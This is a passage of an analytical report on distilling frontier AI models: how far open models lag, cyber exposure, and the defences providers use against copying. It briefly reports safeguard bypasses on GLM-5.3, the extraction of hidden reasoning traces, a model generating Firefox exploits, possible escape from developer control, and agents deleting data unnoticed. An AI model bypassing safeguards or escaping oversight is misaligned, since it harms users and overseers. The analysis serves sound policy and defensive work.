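| Epoch AI | general | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Raschka | general | December 2026 | about 3 months |
| UK AISI | cyber | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The figures come from different tests, so the table does not show a reliable trend. Even on a single index, the lag has risen and fallen. By Raschka's method, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

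The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the general indexes may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work. Raschka notes that laboratories also have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier. If they did, the true lag is longer still.

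None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. A developer's lag depends on its compute, staff, data, priorities and release dates, as well as anything it copied. The three-month gap between K3.1 Pro and Ergo doesn't measure what Moonshot gained by copying, even though US officials accuse Moonshot, and not Amazon, of doing so. The companies differ in too many other ways, and K3.1 Pro might lead Ergo without any copied data.

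Followers also have other ways to catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months. Lambert's estimate of distillation's own contribution, a few months in a particular domain, is still the best available.

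### When three months matter

UK AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable open model.

Suppose defenders need P months from the day a frontier model first reaches a dangerous ability. Attackers get a model with the same ability after a months if someone distils, and after b months if nobody does. Attackers then have the ability before defenders are ready for P − a months in one case and P − b months in the other, or not at all if the result is negative. The extra exposure is:

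E = max(0, P − a) − max(0, P − b)

In an invented example, defenders need six months, and distillation brings the copy forward from month seven to month four. Without distillation, defenders finish a month before the model arrives and there is no exposure. With it, attackers have two months. Changing only the defenders' needs gives very different results:

| Months defenders need | Exposure if the copy arrives in month 7 | Exposure if it arrives in month 4 | Added by distillation |
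|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The same three-month gain makes no difference if defenders need only three months to prepare, because they are ready before either date. It counts in full if they need a year, or if they have no way to protect themselves.

Even when defenders need six months, the gain disappears if an unrelated developer releases an equally capable open model in month four. That release leaves defenders exposed for the remaining two months whether or not anyone distilled.

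In practice, defenders patch flaws at different speeds. A large bank might patch a flaw within hours and a small clinic might never patch it, so a shorter lag exposes only some organisations.

Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long defenders need. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written by Anthropic staff and dated 29 September, says that similarly capable models had reached attackers. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

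Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the head start was about four months, though it may have been longer for some abilities. If we count Barry's six to seven months back from the August release, GLM-5.3's overall cyber score matches those of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in stressing how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, but the model could also be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits while trailing it on the rest of the index.

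Other tests confirm that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaw behind each fix and wrote an attack on it. It could compromise six recent releases for about $1,000 of computing per attack. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

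Finding flaws doesn't by itself make defenders ready, because they also have to write the fixes and get them onto people's machines. Once a fix is public, a capable model can use it to work out what the flaw was. The thousands of flaws found during the head start may have left defenders with many fixes still to deliver.

Defenders do not seem to have been ready by autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, with more people and resources going into repairs, but expects the surge to take a long time to level off. If so, defenders needed more than four months, and each month earlier that a copy arrived would have added a month of exposure. Nobody has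 shown whether distillation made GLM-5.3 arrive earlier, or by how much.

### How many people can run the copy

If a developer keeps a student private, n is limited to its own staff and customers. Publishing the weights permanently extends access to everyone with suitable hardware. This makes n the factor most likely to change by a large multiple in a single day. The number of attackers rises by far less than the number of downloads, though, because nearly everyone who downloads a model is harmless.

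Publishing the weights also means that the developer's computing capacity no longer limits how much the model is used. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model on their own machines. After the release, total use of K3, including by attackers, depended on how much hardware people worldwide were willing to devote to it.

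A model of K3's size still needs a rack of specialised chips, so most individuals have to rent access from a hosting company, which can keep records and refuse customers. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card can be run without a hosting company. According to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, such models matched frontier performance within a year. Criminals who can afford servers may therefore get an ability a few months after frontier models have it, and those with only a good gaming computer may get it within about a year.

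Distillation, authorised or not, is a standard way to make those small models. Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that efficient small models reduce the resources that bad actors need, for instance to produce targeted misinformation at scale. But small students recover less of the teacher's capability, so as models shrink, n tends to rise while s falls. The models that the most people can run may be unable to carry out a long cyberattack.

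### When one student teaches others

The Center for a New American Security warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model's abilities into its own model, others can freely distil from that model. One successful campaign could then benefit developers that never had access to Claude or GPT.

In some ways the second copy is easier to make than the first. If the first student is open-weight, the next developer can get its full probabilities and reasoning traces, which the frontier model's owner would have hidden, and nobody can close the developer's account. The first student may also be a better teacher for a small model than the frontier model was, because it is closer to the small model in ability. Such chains already exist. For example, Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight models.

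But a chain of copies doesn't raise the peak ability by itself. If each student recovers 90% of its teacher's ability, the third student has 0.9³, or about 73%, of the original model's. Each link also takes time, during which the leading companies move further ahead. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. To do better than its teacher, a student usually needs something beyond distillation, such as its own reinforcement learning. This fits Lambert and Brand's observation that rival laboratories have not caught up with the best open models by distilling them.

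For misuse, the first open release usually matters most, because an attacker who can download the original student has no reason to wait for a weaker copy. Later copies add danger when the first student is too big for most people to run, or when its developer keeps the weights private and another developer copies it through an API and releases the copy openly. In the second case, n changes because of a decision by a company that neither the original owner nor the first distiller controls.

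### When copied models speed up AI research

The most far-reaching argument is that the gains from copying could compound. A developer that copies a good coding and research model can use it to build its next model faster, then use that one to build another. The Center for a New American Security thinks AI systems are close to speeding up AI research. It notes that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, says its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training.

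The Center also describes a smaller cycle within training. A model trained on copied answers is a better starting point for reinforcement learning, and the developer can use the improved model's output to train the next base model, so each round starts with a stronger model.

By contrast, Epoch AI thinks the leading companies might pull away from the others even if their advantage in chips stays the same, because they can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought this speed-up was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

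These predictions are compatible. Suppose a follower starts four months behind the leader and, without AI assistance, each would make one month of ordinary progress per month. AI assistance then lets the leader progress 1.5 times as fast. The follower has fewer chips to run its assistants on, so a copied model makes it only 1.2 times as fast. These numbers are invented, but the result after a year is instructive:

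| After 12 months | Follower's progress, in ordinary months | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Follower uses the copied model | 14.4 | about 5 months |
| Follower has no AI assistance | 12.0 | nearly 7 months |

The leader pulls further ahead in both cases, because it makes 18 ordinary months of progress. But the follower ends up more than two ordinary months further along with the copied model than without it. So a widening lag, which Epoch AI expects, would not show that this kind of copying is harmless.

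The example probably exaggerates the effect, because a follower without a copied assistant could usually use a model it had built itself or another developer's open model. Copying would then account only for the difference in research speed between the two assistants. The effect could also help defenders. If they can use the leader's faster-improving models, the time they need to prepare may shrink along with the lag.

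The argument applies most strongly to a well-funded laboratory with many chips and researchers, especially one that supplies a military. A small group could not build a frontier model no matter how good its research assistant was. There is no public evidence yet that a copied model has sped up a laboratory's research by a measured amount. MiniMax said only that M2.7 helped, and M2.7 is the company's own model.

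### What could slow the growth

Reinforcement learning could reduce the share of a teacher's ability that copying transfers. Moonshot appears to have used it to improve K3. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot says it used substantially more reinforcement learning compute for that training, across hundreds of kinds of task. That makes it less likely that most of the improvement came from imitating another model's answers, although Moonshot could have used other models to write or grade the tasks.

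Closed developers may also gain an advantage from user feedback, which distillers can't see. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on this feedback. Distillers might still imitate much of the improved behaviour from the model's answers, so this would slow copying without preventing it.

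A student's own compute also limits how much it can gain from distillation. IAPS notes that, by Anthropic's account, distillation at scale still requires substantial compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and copying can probably compensate for only part of such a difference. Under the scaling formula, if teachers keep improving while students stay the same size, each new teacher adds less, and eventually a better teacher may make the student worse. This would change if Chinese developers got many more chips, because they could train larger students that could use both the better teachers and the extra data.

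Strong open teachers reduce the value of copying closed ones. A developer that distils from the best open model instead of from Claude might be using a teacher only three months behind the frontier, though for hacking skills the gap could be six or seven months.

The developer of the leading open model has no better open model to learn from, so it may gain the most from distilling a closed one. Its release date also determines how soon everyone else gets the resulting abilities. Unauthorised distillation by this developer could therefore matter more than the same amount spread across all the developers behind it.

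## What restricting access does to each kind of harm

A provider cannot sell a useful model without giving customers outputs they can train on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that these include answers, corrections and tool use as well as reasoning traces. Providers can still control who gets access, how much of its reasoning the model shows, and which models they sell, though each control also burdens honest users. Most of these defences target large commercial campaigns, so they protect revenue better than they protect the public from an attack.

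### Finding copiers among the customers

A coding request looks much the same whether it comes from someone distilling the model or an ordinary programmer. Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one organisation. According to Interconnects, the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which works out to roughly 700 exchanges per account. Many honest programmers use Claude that much, so a per-account usage limit low enough to stop the fraudulent accounts would have stopped those programmers too.

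*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from published reports that providers have probably detected most campaigns only in hindsight. Detection seems to be getting faster. According to 许, by October 2026 Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt.

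Closing an account achieves little if the same company can open another. Providers can make that harder by verifying customers, for example with proof of identity or a business registration. This makes false accounts more expensive and gives the provider an identifiable party to sue. It also burdens students, independent researchers and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous. Nobody knows how much verification reduces copying by itself, because providers use it alongside other measures.

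Even a very accurate detector flags many honest users if copying is rare. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are real attempts, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 950 real attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

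Since 24 September, Anthropic has again been charging for requests that such safeguards block. Accounts that keep sending them also face tighter limits. Penalising repeated attempts is fairer than penalising a single one because an ordinary user is unlikely to trigger a false alarm twice, though a researcher who studies how models reason may trigger one every day.

### Hiding the reasoning

The best evidence is for hiding reasoning traces. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences that change a teacher's output, using 10,000 prompts, a 14B Qwen teacher and a 7B Qwen student. Removing the worked reasoning cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4%. None of the other defences had a large effect on any of the three benchmarks. Removing the reasoning did not lower the student's programming score, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

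Developers' own experiments also found that students learn more from full traces than from summaries. Anthropic found that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, 许 reports. OpenAI got better results from exact traces than from summaries when it trained a student on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

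Javaheri and colleagues doubt that the protection lasts. They trained small student models on mathematics using only what the APIs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 openly return. Where they also had full traces, these students did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full traces.

OpenAI's result seems to contradict this, because its students also had some reinforcement learning and the gap remained. But that training was light, and the tasks were different. Both results could be right under the earlier formula for groups of 16 attempts. If full traces would raise a student's success rate to 5% and summaries only to 2%, the share of groups with at least one success falls from 56% to 28%. The distiller can make up for that with about twice as many attempts. If summaries leave the success rate at 0.1%, almost no groups contain a success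 and the loss is much harder to recover. Hiding traces should therefore protect the hardest abilities best. The students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, so nobody has yet tested this at the scale of a leading laboratory.

Distillers have also found ways to make models reveal their hidden traces. In October, Anthropic said it had responded by restricting how customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation and which models and organisations can read stored reasoning. It had also added the classifier and the penalties for repeated attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

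A cut of that size could still leave a large campaign with plenty of text. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, or 15 billion tokens at the low end of Lambert's assumed length, which is more than three times the R1 training set. This comparison favours the distiller, since many of those exchanges probably contained no full trace. Even so, cutting the data by 99% may reduce what the student learns by less than 99%.

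OpenAI reported a larger improvement in November. In its internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the new rate, an attacker needs about 500 attempts for each success instead of about two, which gives OpenAI many more chances to notice. But internal tests cover only the attacks OpenAI thought to try.

Hiding reasoning also creates a safety risk. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without it, a customer may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something. Outside researchers lose a way to study how a model reaches its decisions. Anthropic acknowledges smaller drawbacks: some developers have to update their software, and the classifier blocks a few legitimate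 requests.

### Answers that are harder to learn from

A provider could instead show the reasoning but choose words that a student would learn badly from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small proxy model that stands in for the unknown student. The method slightly shifts the weights of a copy of the proxy in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy assigns a word a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that word would tend to make a student worse at the task too.

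Write p(w) for the teacher's probability of a word w, P(w) for the proxy's and P′(w) for the worsened copy's. The method calculates:

Δ(w) = [log P′(w) − log P(w)] / ε

new probability of w ∝ p(w) · exp(λ · Δ(w))

Here ε is the size of the shift in the proxy's weights, and λ sets how strongly the teacher favours harmful words. (The second line assumes the teacher's normal sampling temperature is 1.) In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

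| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | −1 | 0.38 |
| then | 0.30 | +1 | 0.52 |
| hence | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

All three words make sense to a reader, but the teacher now usually picks "then", which harms the student. Over thousands of words, these small harms are supposed to add up.

Savani and colleagues used a 7B teacher and a 3B student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's word choices more random, the student got that much worse only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

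Accuracy is a poor measure of what readers lose, though, because a teacher can reach the right answer through reasoning that no customer could follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered traces were often ungrammatical, contained nonsense words or got stuck repeating themselves. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched language partway through an answer to an English question. Later methods try to keep the text readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), for example, rewrites each trace after the model has produced it, keeping the information people need.

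Reinforcement learning weakens this defence too. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, reinforcement learning brought the student almost level with a student of an undefended teacher, and it still did better than a student that had copied nothing. Only the highest strength did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher useless to customers.

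Cruder changes to the answers had little effect even without reinforcement learning. In Jiang's experiment, a student trained on heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% on MATH-500, slightly higher than one trained on the originals. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered a conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 but left mathematics and programming scores almost unchanged. A provider that did this would also give wrong answers to its customers. Jiang's student was already capable before distillation, so it may have had little to gain or lose from the training.

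A provider can spare most customers by altering answers only for suspected copiers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of a model's reasoning when a detector flags the user, and report that this consistently makes student models worse while mostly keeping the answers correct. The copier pays for the data and discovers the problem only after training on it. But Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that the detector works, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse reasoning without being told.

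Anthropic has used hidden interventions for a related purpose. Its June announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), said that safeguards invisible to users would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at developing competing models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its interventions against distillation itself are visible to users. Hidden interventions are a particular problem for outside researchers, who can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model's limits or from a safeguard.

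### Recognising a copy afterwards

Marking a model's text may help prove copying, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, the model slightly favours a secret half of the possible words at each point. Unmarked text of 1,000 words would contain about 500 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be almost four standard deviations higher, which is very unlikely by chance. If a student model picks up the same preference from its training data, the teacher's owner can look for it in the student's text.

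Such evidence could support a lawsuit or a sanctions decision, but it would not show how much the student model gained, or whether its developer took the text directly or trained on another company's copy. Javaheri and colleagues add that subtle patterns in text are fragile. Marking affects honest users little if it changes the text only slightly, but it labels any text they publish as machine-written.

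### Withholding the strongest models

Nobody can distil a model through an API if its owner gives no one access. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, which only trusted defenders could use. Other customers could use only weaker models.

A provider can also withhold answers on one subject. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly defeated one rival's attempt to copy its cyber skills, according to Javaheri and colleagues. The block also takes a useful tool away from honest security professionals, but Javaheri and colleagues consider the trade-off sensible in this field. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a student model also gains from harmless-looking answers, so a subject block can't stop all the relevant learning.

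Keeping a model private reduces the danger from copies but leaves the danger from the original. The model can still escape its developer's control, and staff can still misuse it or use it to build a stronger one. Refusing to sell OpenAI's models, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders also have less chance to find a private model's flaws, and the danger may grow if the company relies on the model more heavily internally.

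### The delays of November 2026

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in late 2026, when the defences and a new US rule on overseas computing tightened within weeks of each other. The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed its November date for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and hoped to release it by the end of the year. One of Reuters' anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to the defences. A person familiar with Moonshot said the defences had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

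The computing rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting US chips in other countries, which avoided the ban on importing them. The rule requires an export licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives such companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). The article also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

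The reports attribute different delays to the two causes:

| Delay | Main cause given | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 slips from November to the end of the year | partly distillation defences | November date missed |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | computing rule | possible |
| Kimi K4 slips to about mid-2027 | total loss of overseas computing | possible |

Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 and usually leaves six months between major models, so K4 would normally arrive around January. The longest predicted delay, about six months, has therefore not happened yet, and it depends on losing chips. The rule came too late to explain much of Z.AI's missed date, unless data centres had started turning Chinese customers away in advance. The defences therefore account for part of a delay of a month or two.

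Even that may be an overstatement. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in the meantime. A training run of that size can be delayed for many reasons. The attribution also rests on one anonymous source.

A short delay fits the earlier predictions of Lambert, Xu and Millidge fairly well, though the reports are evidence against the view that there would be no effect. The reports also give little support to the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If it were, losing most of the supply would have done more than postpone a release.

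It is too early to be confident, though, because laboratories may still be training on text they collected before the defences tightened. For the same reason, the strong results of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, don't show that the defences failed.

Moonshot's change of teachers suggests that it still finds distillation worthwhile and can partly replace a teacher it has lost. Anthropic had warned in October that copiers would move to less protected models unless other developers also improved their defences. If Google and Meta improve theirs, the next delay could be longer.

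The coming months may help show which of the two causes matters more. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot rents computing power abroad and so is more exposed to the rule. If both fall behind by a similar amount, the defences become a more likely explanation, but if Moonshot falls much further behind, the chips probably matter more.

### Which remedy helps against which harm

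The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remedy helps against four harms:

| Remedy | Lost revenue and lead | State laboratory that copies | Small group that copies | Dangerous open model built independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing contracts | some | little | little | none |
| Customer checks and campaign detection | much | some delay | uncertain | none |
| Hiding reasoning traces | some | some delay | some | none |
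| Blocking a dangerous subject | little | some | some | none |
| Withholding the whole model | protects the lead, loses sales | much | much | none |

The column for small groups differs most from the one for revenue. A company improving a whole commercial model wants millions of answers, whereas Jahan and Sun trained their medical student model on 25,000. Looking for industrial volumes of queries therefore works well for protecting a business but is likely to miss a few people working on one dangerous subject. Hiding reasoning traces may work better against such a group than against a large laboratory, because the group can't afford much reinforcement learning to make up for the missing reasoning. Checking who wants help with a dangerous subject, and why, also suits this threat better than limiting everyone's use.

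None of these remedies affects a dangerous open model whose developer copied nothing. Criminals can download it however well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their own models. Protection depends on what the developer does before release and how quickly defenders can prepare. Moonshot, for example, deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it. Fixing software vulnerabilities faster helps against attacks that use distilled models, independently developed models or stolen access.

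Defences against copying can still give defenders more time to prepare, but only while the strongest open models depend on copying.
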